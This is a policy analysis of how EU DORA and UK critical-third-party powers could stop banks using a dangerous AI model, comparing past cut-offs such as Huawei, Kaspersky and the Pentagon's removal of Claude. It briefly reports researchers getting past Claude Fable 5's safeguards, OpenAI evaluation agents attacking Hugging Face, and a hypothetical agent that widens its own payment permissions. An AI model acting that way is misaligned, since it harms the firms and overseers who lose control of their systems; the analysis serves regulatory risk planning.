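The durations below are assumptions for one bank leaving the hypothetical screening company. The prepared bank already has a contract with a second company and sends it a small share of payments every week.

| Step | Unprepared bank | Prepared bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 3 weeks | Already done |
| Finding and contracting a substitute | 12 weeks | Already done |
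| Data transfer | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Rebuilding connections and rules | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Testing | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Parallel running | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cut-over | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 37–38 weeks, depending on overlap | 6 weeks |

Almost all of the difference comes from work the bank can do before anyone suspects the provider. Sending real payments to the second company matters more than signing the contract, because an unused connection may stop working without anyone noticing.

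A manual fallback is cheaper but can handle much less. If the bank processes 2 million card payments a day, checking the riskiest 1% by hand would mean checking 20,000 payments. At five minutes each, this would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. The bank could instead apply crude rules for a few days, such as blocking unusually large payments to new merchants, and accept that it would stop some honest customers. A manual fallback might work well for the language model that sorts alerts if the fraud team still had enough people who knew how to sort them.

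The bank can also rehearse losing the service by switching it off for an hour on a quiet morning, then for a day. This would show whether the inventory is complete and whether the fallback works. The PRA warns that tests can themselves create risks, such as data theft.

Standby arrangements cost money every year, even though the bank may never need them. The bank pays a second company, maintains two connections and trains staff on both services. It also gives another company access to customer data, which gives attackers another target. The large banks in the ECB's analysis spent an average of about €83.9 million a year on ICT outsourcing. If we assume that standby arrangements add 5%, the average bank would pay about €4.2 million more a year. A full duplicate of a cloud platform could cost far more.

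The PRA's expectations vary by firm. If a significant firm moves its core banking platform to the cloud, the PRA may expect it to choose one or more of the most resilient options, while a smaller firm can use less resilient ones. A sensible bank would start with services that it cannot interrupt for more than a few hours and that a second supplier can provide.

### When every bank needs the same substitute

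Exit plans that look sound individually can fail when many firms use them at once. If the screening company has three serious competitors, a hundred banks may have named the same one as their alternative. Article 28 does not require anyone to check whether that competitor could take on all of them. The market is already concentrated, since half of the large banks' spending on critical external services goes to 30 providers.

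If each of the three competitors can connect five new banks a month, they would need 20 months to connect all 300. If 100 banks already had a working second supplier, connecting the other 200 would take a little over 13 months. Even the prepared banks could have trouble if their suppliers had promised the same spare capacity to several customers. A bank that wants to be sure of a place would have to pay for reserved capacity, which would raise the cost of preparation further.

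If the banks all moved at the same time, they could also create a new concentration. If most of the 300 banks went to the largest competitor, that company would become as hard to replace as the one they had just left, while taking on new customers faster than it ever had.

In a 2019 review of insurers that outsource policy administration, the PRA found that some proposed to act together with other customers if a shared supplier failed. The PRA also considered it good practice to recognise that step-in rights, which let a customer take over the running of its service, are hard to use when the supplier runs one system for many customers. Banks could similarly agree in advance to fund a joint team to keep a shared service running, though this would help little if the order required them all to stop using it.

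Supervisors can reduce the competition for substitutes by giving banks different deadlines. Banks with a working alternative could leave first, which would quickly reduce the number exposed to the risk. Or the most exposed banks could go first and get the scarce places with new suppliers. Either way, before setting the first deadline, supervisors would need to know how many customers the substitutes could take each month.

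## How fast past orders and service cut-offs took effect

No Article 42 order is publicly known, so evidence about speed has to come from other fields. Eight cases have a public record detailed enough to show how many days each took. In four, an authority ordered customers to stop using a product or to change how they used it. In the other four, the provider stopped the service because an authority ordered it to or because sanctions made it risky to continue.

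### Orders with months or years to comply

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection law against EU institutions. On 8 March 2024, after an investigation of almost three years, it decided that the European Commission had broken that law in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and had not properly protected data that left the EU. The EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend data flows to countries that the EU does not recognise as protecting data adequately, starting on 9 December 2024, 276 days after the decision.

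The order did not require the Commission to give up the software. The EDPS had allowed nine months partly so that the Commission could carry on its public tasks, and no interruption to its work is known. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, but the deadline did not change. In July 2025, 490 days after the decision, the EDPS concluded that the Commission now complied and closed the case. The Commission could fix the problems only because Microsoft cooperated.

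The UK's removal of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from 5G networks is the slowest case. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chip technology, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it was no longer confident it could manage the risks of the company's future equipment. The government announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027. Parliament did not grant the necessary powers until November 2021, and the government issued binding directions to 35 operators on 13 October 2022.

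UK operators had to stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately. They had 444 days to remove existing Huawei equipment from the network core, where the most sensitive functions run, and 1,905 days to remove it from 5G altogether. The government had first proposed January 2023 for the core, but moved the date to December 2023 after some operators warned that rushing could cause outages. BT reportedly missed the later date for a small part of its core. In 2020, ministers expected the removal and earlier restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

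US agencies removed the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky much sooner. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive giving civilian agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to start removing it. The department was worried that the Russian government could use the software to get into federal systems. Congress then banned Kaspersky products across the federal government, with effect from 1 October 2018, 383 days after the directive. A district court dismissed Kaspersky's lawsuits in May 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal that November.

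Federal agencies depended little on Kaspersky software. About 15% of agencies found any, and Kaspersky valued the federal licences at less than $54,000. Agencies could choose among many other antivirus products. Kaspersky code inside other companies' products would have been harder to find, and the 2017 directive excluded it, but the ban that Congress passed included it.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

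Of these cases, the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's models in 2026 is the most similar to a bank leaving an AI provider. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

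A contract dispute led to the cut-off. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. At 3:47 pm that day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so.

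On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Three days later, despite the finding of urgency, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Davies told commanders to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. She could grant exemptions beyond the deadline, but only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify their own compliance by the 180-day deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, thought most would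 find this very hard. They might not be able to tell, for example, whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

#### When the Pentagon finished

The Pentagon missed its six-month deadline. On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, day 220 and 39 days after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The reason for the delay is unclear. Davies may have granted exemptions, but none has become public.

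Accounts of the last few months conflict. Michael claimed that all the work on Maven, a Palantir platform the military uses to organise intelligence and other data, had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and still in use the week before the October statement, including in military operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Maven had switched models and other teams had not. But Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. The 220-day figure depends on the Pentagon's own statement.

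A former defence official at Georgetown University told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove AI tools once they are integrated. The Pentagon also had to bring in replacements, and signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI while the dispute went through the courts. Anthropic's behaviour probably does not explain the delay, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered before the ban to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

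Nobody seems to have measured how much the change disrupted military work. Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He also thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

Smaller companies reacted within days. Ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had large defence contracts to lose and presumably fewer systems to change than larger companies.

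#### What the courts changed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, a judge blocked the ban on 26 March but paused her order for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So the Pentagon could continue the removal under that law.

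The California court gave its final judgment on 27 August, six months after the ban. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not shown an urgent need to act before the company could respond. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and accepted the outbreak of the Iran war as a reason to act quickly.

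The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Under the law in the Washington case, the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive. The Washington ruling covers only Defense Department work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

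Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Contractors remain at risk in the meantime because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Depending on their contracts, they may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to.

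### Cut-offs within hours or days

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. On 6 April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Alfa-Bank and its subsidiaries. Microsoft and other companies stopped serving the bank, and its staff lost their email. An Amsterdam court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April, 16 days after the sanctions. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme had to repay savers up to €100,000 each.

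The bank still had assets, but it failed because it could no longer operate. Losing its technology was only part of the reason, since sanctions also made other banks and business partners unwilling to deal with it. No complete timetable of the suppliers' withdrawals seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how long the bank could have survived the loss of its technology alone.

Microsoft also suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refining company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. Employees lost Outlook email and Teams, and the company turned to an Indian email provider. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that EU sanctions did not apply in India. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them and before the court had decided the case.

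Italy's data protection authority acted against the provider directly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. ChatGPT had leaked some users' payment details and conversation titles on 20 March. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. On 11 April it set out what OpenAI had to change, and the service returned on 28 April, 28 days after the block.

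During the block, users could still reach the same technology through Microsoft's Bing, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that use of tools for evading censorship rose. In their first analysis, the output of Italian programmers fell by about half over two working days and then recovered. In their later results, experienced programmers did less well on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work. The damage was probably small, but ChatGPT was only four months old and few companies depended on it.

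#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cyber defence partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement in *13th June 2026*. At 12:25 am the next day, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had already disabled both models completely, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

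CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the Commerce Department had used export controls and did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided to disconnect everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the order allowed no time to build one. American users lost access even though the order did not cover them.

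The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If these findings are right, the stop prevented little harm. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government does not seem to have published its evidence.

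On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, while customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

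Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most users could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. There seems to be no estimate of their losses.

Some of the disruption came after the model returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, measured Fable 5's debugging score falling from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* cautioned that nobody had independently verified this. A company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would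 have had to test it again.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who had to act | Trigger | Time from decision to effect | Extension, reversal or ruling | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Provider | A way past the model's safeguards | About 7 hours at most | Government lifted the order after 18 days | All users lost a new model; more blocked requests afterwards |
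| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Provider | Data leak and doubts about the legal basis | 1 day | Service returned after 28 days | Brief and mixed effects on programmers |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Provider | EU sanctions on the customer | 4 days | Microsoft restored service after about 8 days, before a ruling | Loss of email and Teams |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Several providers | US sanctions on the customer and its parent | Within 16 days | None | The bank failed |
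| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Customer and its contractors | Dispute over limits on use | 220 days | 39 days late; one court ruled against the ban, another upheld it | Lost business for Anthropic; effect on military work unmeasured |
| Microsoft 365 at the European Commission, 2024 | Customer | Data protection breaches | 276 days to the deadline | Deadline unchanged; compliance confirmed after 490 days | No known interruption |
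| Kaspersky in US agencies, 2017 | Customers | Fear of Russian access | 90 days to begin removal; 383 to the full ban | Courts rejected Kaspersky's challenges | Little known disruption |
| Huawei in UK 5G networks, 2022 | Customers | Security of future equipment | Immediate for new equipment; 444 days for the core; 1,905 for the rest | 11 more months for the core than first proposed | Up to £2 billion and slower 5G, by ministers' estimate |

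Eight cases are too few for a meaningful average. All eight became public, often because somebody sued, so quick and quiet removals are probably missing. Only one case, Amsterdam Trade Bank, involved a bank, and no financial supervisor ordered its suppliers to leave. The day counts also have different end points. The Pentagon's count ends with a claim that the work was complete, while the Huawei and Kaspersky counts end with legal deadlines that some users may have missed.

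Still, every provider stop took effect within 16 days, while customers had at least about six months to complete a removal.

### Why the provider stops were faster

The difference is partly legal. Sanctions and export controls threaten the provider itself with penalties, so a cautious provider stops service early and may cut off more than the law requires. Anthropic disconnected Americans whom the directive did not cover, and Microsoft cut off an Indian customer and then restored the service within days. The orders to customers all gave them time to adjust, as an Article 42 order would.

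An order to a provider can also allow time to comply. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered Kaspersky itself to stop supplying American customers, giving it about 30 days to end new sales and 100 days to end updates. The 100 days were roughly as long as federal agencies had in 2017 to begin removing the same software. The Italian and Fable 5 stops were fast because the authorities required them to take effect immediately, as a UK regulator can in a direction.

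How much users depend on the service matters at least as much. The two Anthropic cases occurred within four months of each other, and the same government cited national security in both. Users lost Fable 5 in hours, while the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. Fable 5 had been public for three days. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems on which no other company's models ran, and needed it during a war. The Pentagon chose a six-month phase-out, which the law did not require, and then overran it.

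An order to Anthropic might not have stopped the Pentagon's use any faster. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to its technology once the Pentagon had installed it in a national security system. A provider can switch off a service it runs itself, such as Fable 5 or Microsoft's email, but not software that runs entirely on the customer's own machines.

The Huawei and Kaspersky removals also fit this explanation. An agency could replace antivirus software with a competing product, whereas a mobile operator had to rebuild parts of a working network. Both orders stemmed from distrust of a foreign supplier, so the difference in speed probably had little to do with how serious the authorities thought the danger was.

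Authorities also differed in how much harm they would accept. Sanctions are meant to hurt their target, so the failure of Amsterdam Trade Bank did not defeat their purpose. The EDPS wanted to protect personal data without stopping the Commission's work, and timed its order accordingly. A bank supervisor is in a position much closer to the EDPS's, because it could hardly let a bank fail to correct a supplier's weakness.

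The fast cut-offs were also easier to undo. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic restored their services within 8 to 28 days, and customers could resume using them as before, apart from any new restrictions. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon could use Claude again but would not have to, and it has already paid to move to other models. Courts had months to examine the Pentagon's ban before it took full effect, but the California judgment came only on the day the phase-out was due to end. In the Fable 5 case, customers lost the model before anyone could have asked a court to intervene.

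## Applying the financial powers to a dangerous AI service

A financial authority could use the critical-provider powers against a dangerous AI model only if a designated company supplies the model and the danger extends to the financial sector. Neither the EU nor the UK list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, so for now authorities can use the powers against such models only through the cloud companies and software suppliers on the lists.

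### How AI models reach banks

Most financial firms build on models that another company trained. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows based on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that customers adapt to their own tasks. OpenAI's models were the most common, used by 76% of industry respondents, ahead of Google's (57%) and Anthropic's (35%). These figures are a weak measure of how much firms depend on the models, because a firm that only uses a model to summarise meetings presumably counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

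In a 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems the firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

The same model can reach a bank in four ways.

| Route | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
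| Directly from the developer | No Article 42 order, because no developer is on the list; the supervisor can still act on the bank under Article 50 or its general powers | No direction or prohibition notice until the Treasury designates the developer; the FCA or PRA can impose requirements on the bank |
| Through a designated cloud company | Recommendation to the cloud company, then a possible order to the bank | Direction to the cloud company, or a prohibition notice after a breach |
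| Inside another supplier's software | Article 42 order if the software supplier is on the list | Direction or prohibition notice if the software supplier is on the list |
| Downloaded and run on the bank's own machines | Probably no ICT service, so only the powers over the bank | Only the powers over the bank |

Authorities have the most options when a dangerous AI model is sold through a cloud company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both the EU and UK lists of critical providers and all three sell access to other companies' models. But access to a single AI model may not be among the systemic services that UK regulators oversee. If it isn't, they would struggle to find the breach they need for a prohibition notice. They could still direct the cloud company to stop offering the model to banks, and refusing would be a breach.

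A bank might also buy software from a supplier that is not on the list but calls a model through Amazon's cloud. Article 42 covers the use of a service "provided by" a critical provider, and it is unclear whether that includes a bank that has never dealt with Amazon. The criteria for designation count indirect reliance through subcontractors, which supports a broad reading. If Article 42 does not apply, the supervisor would have to use its general powers over the bank.

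### Singling out one model

Under a partial Article 42 order, a bank could stop using one model and keep its files and other programs with the same cloud company. This is usually easy when the bank calls the model directly, because its administrators can block that model for everyone.

Applying the powers is harder if the model is inside a product. Suppose the hypothetical screening company uses a language model to write a short explanation for each blocked payment and to read the payment's description as part of calculating the risk score. Banks could give up the explanations at once. But if the company cannot calculate a score without the model, an order to stop using it would in practice stop the screening too.

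A UK regulator could deal with this by issuing a prohibition notice that lets the company keep serving banks only if it replaces the model. In the EU, the Lead Overseer could only recommend that the company replace it, and the bank cannot change its supplier's software.

The bank must first know that a product uses the model. Wraight reports that only 24% of UK respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they develop themselves, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group of firms and other experts also discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank could therefore truthfully report that a product did not use the dangerous model, and a supplier's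 update could make that report wrong within days.

UK regulators should soon have better information about which third parties firms rely on. From 18 March 2027, certain firms must keep registers of their material third-party arrangements and submit them every year. The FCA expects the data to help identify candidates for designation, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). An annual register will still be out of date for a product whose model changes every few months.

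### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the official replies

In its report of 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers, and wanted this done by the end of 2026. It also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specific to AI. The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach, and said it did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for over a year.

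All three rejected the "wait and see" description in replies that the committee published on 16 April, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury argued that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. It was gathering evidence on possible designations and expected to make its first decisions that year, as Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports.

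Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. She said the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in a way that posed a systemic risk, but she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". She also offered to include AI scenarios in the Bank's broader stress tests and in its cyber and operational tests.

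Three months later, the Bank of England was more worried about AI threats from outside the banks. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability. This is consistent with Breeden's letter, since attackers can use a model against a bank that has never bought it.

The FCA still did not ask for more powers over AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee on 13 October that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

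Designation takes about six months, so the Treasury could meet the committee's deadline for AI providers only if it has already begun the process in private.

### Whether to designate AI developers

Designating an AI developer would give regulators a new power to stop its service. If the developer were already on the UK list when one of its models became dangerous, a regulator could issue a direction the same day instead of waiting months for a designation.

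Designation would also give regulators access to information. Under section 312P of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, they can require documents from a designated provider, commission an expert report on it and, with a warrant, enter its premises. Banks that rely on a supplier's assurances can pass on little beyond what the supplier tells them.

The market is fairly concentrated. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers of model access made up 54% of the relationships that UK firms reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of the three largest model providers at 44% in the previous survey. Part of the increase may come from changes in the survey. The Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions differed, and that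 most detailed findings come from 105 firms.

The main argument against designation is that perhaps no developer yet meets the legal test. Most of the AI agents that firms have deployed recommend actions to staff, who decide, and only 2% of survey respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. If the model behind these agents became unavailable for a day, many banks would work more slowly but still make their payments.

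Reliance on cloud companies is also still more concentrated, with the top three making up 79% of reported cloud relationships. Regulators that oversee those companies already have some influence over the models the companies sell, and might prefer to spend their limited staff time on overseeing them.

The test also fits AI dangers poorly. It concerns what happens if a service fails or stops, whereas a dangerous model may work reliably while it does harm. It seems fair to read "failure in" the provision of a service as including a service that runs but gives corrupted results, but it would be a stretch to call a model a failed service because it is useful to criminals.

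The survey figures don't show whether any developer meets the test. Third-party AI makes up 53% of highly material systems, but that figure covers many suppliers and includes older kinds of machine learning. The Treasury would need to know which payment, clearing and lending services would stop if one developer's models became unavailable, and the 2027 registers may provide some of this information.

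The case for designating at least the most widely used developer will probably become strong as banks let AI agents do more. One reason not to wait until the last moment is that regulators need to learn how a developer's systems work before an emergency.

### When an AI danger is a financial risk

DORA defines ICT risk as any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of network and information systems that could compromise their security, or the operations and services that depend on them. Three hypothetical models would differ greatly in how well they fit this definition and in how strongly the UK regulators' objectives would justify a direction.

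#### A model that corrupts a bank's data

Suppose a bank uses a model to copy figures from loan documents into its records. After an update, the model gets a figure wrong in one out of every 500 documents. If the bank processes 20,000 documents a month, it would add 40 false records in that time without noticing.

This is an ICT risk because the bank can no longer trust its records. In the UK, the PRA could act to protect the bank's soundness, and the FCA could act to protect its borrowers. The Bank of England would have a weaker case if only one bank were affected. If 200 similar banks had received the same update, they would together add 8,000 false records a month, and it would be much easier to argue that the update threatened confidence in the financial system.

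An order to stop using the model would prevent new errors, but the bank would still have to find the old ones, perhaps by rereading thousands of documents.

#### A model that acts without authority

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its payment system so it can check invoices. The agent starts paying them too, then changes its own permissions so it can pay larger ones.

This also falls within DORA's definition. It would still do so if the agent used the bank's computers to attack another company, because the bank would have lost control of its own systems. However, the bank chose to give the agent access to payments, so its supervisor could treat this as poor risk management and order the bank under Article 50 to remove the access. That would avoid the 35 to 238 days that Article 42 takes, and might solve the problem without an order to stop using the model.

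#### A model dangerous mainly to people outside finance

The powers are poorly suited to a model that helps criminals attack hospitals or make weapons but works well for banks. A bank that uses such a model to sort complaints faces no obvious ICT risk. In the preamble to DORA, European Union lawmakers mention that technology makes "society as a whole" more vulnerable, but the powers they gave authorities are for protecting financial entities. The preamble leaves safeguarding national security to member states.

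Ordering banks to stop using the model would not stop attackers from using it to break into banks, and it could leave banks worse off if they were using the model to find weaknesses in their own software. An authority might still cite the threat from attackers as a reason for an order. UK firms take that threat seriously, and according to Lewis Silkin, 80% of survey respondents expect the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

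A UK direction could conceivably go further, because it need not be limited to services for financial firms. If the Treasury had designated the developer, the Bank of England could direct it to withdraw the model from everyone, on the ground that attackers were using it against banks. A court might doubt that Parliament meant to let a financial regulator cut off hospitals and schools from a model. The Bank's case would be strongest for a short suspension during an actual attack on the banking system.

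A supervisor also has a reason to make banks prepare for losing a model that is dangerous to the public, because another authority may suddenly stop it, as happened with Claude Fable 5. The loss could disrupt a bank, which makes it an ICT risk even if the model itself never harms the bank. The supervisor could therefore require a tested replacement, but this risk would not justify an order to stop using a model that still worked.

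### The timetable against the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation, were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

The later dates below are hypothetical. They would apply if a financial authority had enough evidence on 20 July to start its procedure and, for the last date, if an examination of OpenAI also ended that day.

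| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2026 | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July 2026 | The attack ends, on the day the first UK designations take effect | 2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July 2026 | OpenAI attributes it to its own agents | 9 |
| 20 July 2026 | Earliest UK direction, if OpenAI had been on the UK list | 9 |
| 24 August 2026 | Earliest Article 42 order, if OpenAI had been on the EU list | 44 |
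| About 20 January 2027 | Earliest UK direction, if the Treasury first had to designate OpenAI | About 193 |
| 15 March 2027 | Article 42 order on the ordinary timetable, if OpenAI had been on the EU list | 247 |

For nine days nobody publicly identified the company a regulator should send an order to, so faster legal procedures alone would have made little difference. Even a same-day direction would have come a week after the attack ended and could only have helped to prevent a second one.

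An order would also have had to stop the evaluation in which the agents were taking part. OpenAI was running that evaluation itself, so a bank that stopped using ChatGPT would not have affected it, and an Article 42 order would have achieved nothing whenever it was issued. If OpenAI had been designated, a direction to it could in theory have covered its evaluations, provided the Bank of England thought that similar agents might attack the financial system.

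Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so by 16 July supervisors could have taken the more modest step of asking banks to pause their downloads and check the files they had recently downloaded. Supervisors would not have needed to know who the attacker was.

The legal timetable suits slower dangers better. The bank with 40 false loan records a month would add about 47 during the 35 days of the shortest EU procedure, and could probably correct them. On the ordinary timetable it would add more than 300. This assumes that somebody has noticed the errors.

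### How much of a model's use an order would stop

Consider a hypothetical model that financial firms and others use worldwide. Finance accounts for 20% of its use. Of that, 60% runs through designated providers, and the authorities that decide to act cover 75% of this part. The share that stops is:

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.09, or 9%

Of the remaining 91%, 80 percentage points are outside finance, 8 are within finance but through suppliers that are not on a list, and 3 are at firms whose authorities did not act.

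| Change to the example | Share of the model's use that stops |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A third of the affected use moves to a supplier not on a list | 6% |
| Every authority acts | 12% |
| All of finance's use runs through designated providers | 15% |
| Every authority acts and all of finance's use runs through designated providers | 20% |

The inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have published real figures for any model. But an order that covers only financial firms can stop at most finance's share of the model's use. Designating more developers and coordinating more authorities can raise the result to that limit but not above it.

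The second row may describe the most realistic problem. If the order covers the model only when a cloud company supplies it, a bank could open an account with the developer and keep using the model. A supervisor can prevent this by telling the bank not to use the model from any source, but it would need a power other than Article 42 to cover supply by the developer.

A 9% cut in use could reduce the danger a lot or hardly at all, depending on the type of harm. If the model corrupts loan records, the relevant figure is the 45% of financial use that stops. If it helps criminals make weapons, the cut might prevent nothing, because the banks were not misusing it. The cut could still put pressure on the developer, which might lose about 9% of its income from the model and worry that other customers would leave too.

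### Orders short of a full stop

Authorities can also order a milder measure than full suspension. The times in this table are assumptions for a bank that knows where it uses the model.

| Order | What changes | Time to comply | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new uses | The bank cannot add the model to more products or teams | Same day | All existing uses |
| No action without approval | Staff must approve each payment or change before it happens | Hours to days | Advice, drafts and access to data |
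| Replacement of one model | The bank moves to another model, with the same supplier if possible | Days to months | The supplier's other services |
| Full suspension | The bank stops using the whole AI service | Hours if it has a fallback, otherwise months | Nothing from that service |

#### No new uses

Article 42(6) mentions both the "use" and the "deployment" of a service, so a supervisor could probably suspend new deployments alone. In the UK, a prohibition notice can ban new arrangements with a provider. Extending a bank's use of the model to another team under its existing contract might not count as a new arrangement, but the regulator could restrict this by attaching a condition to the service.

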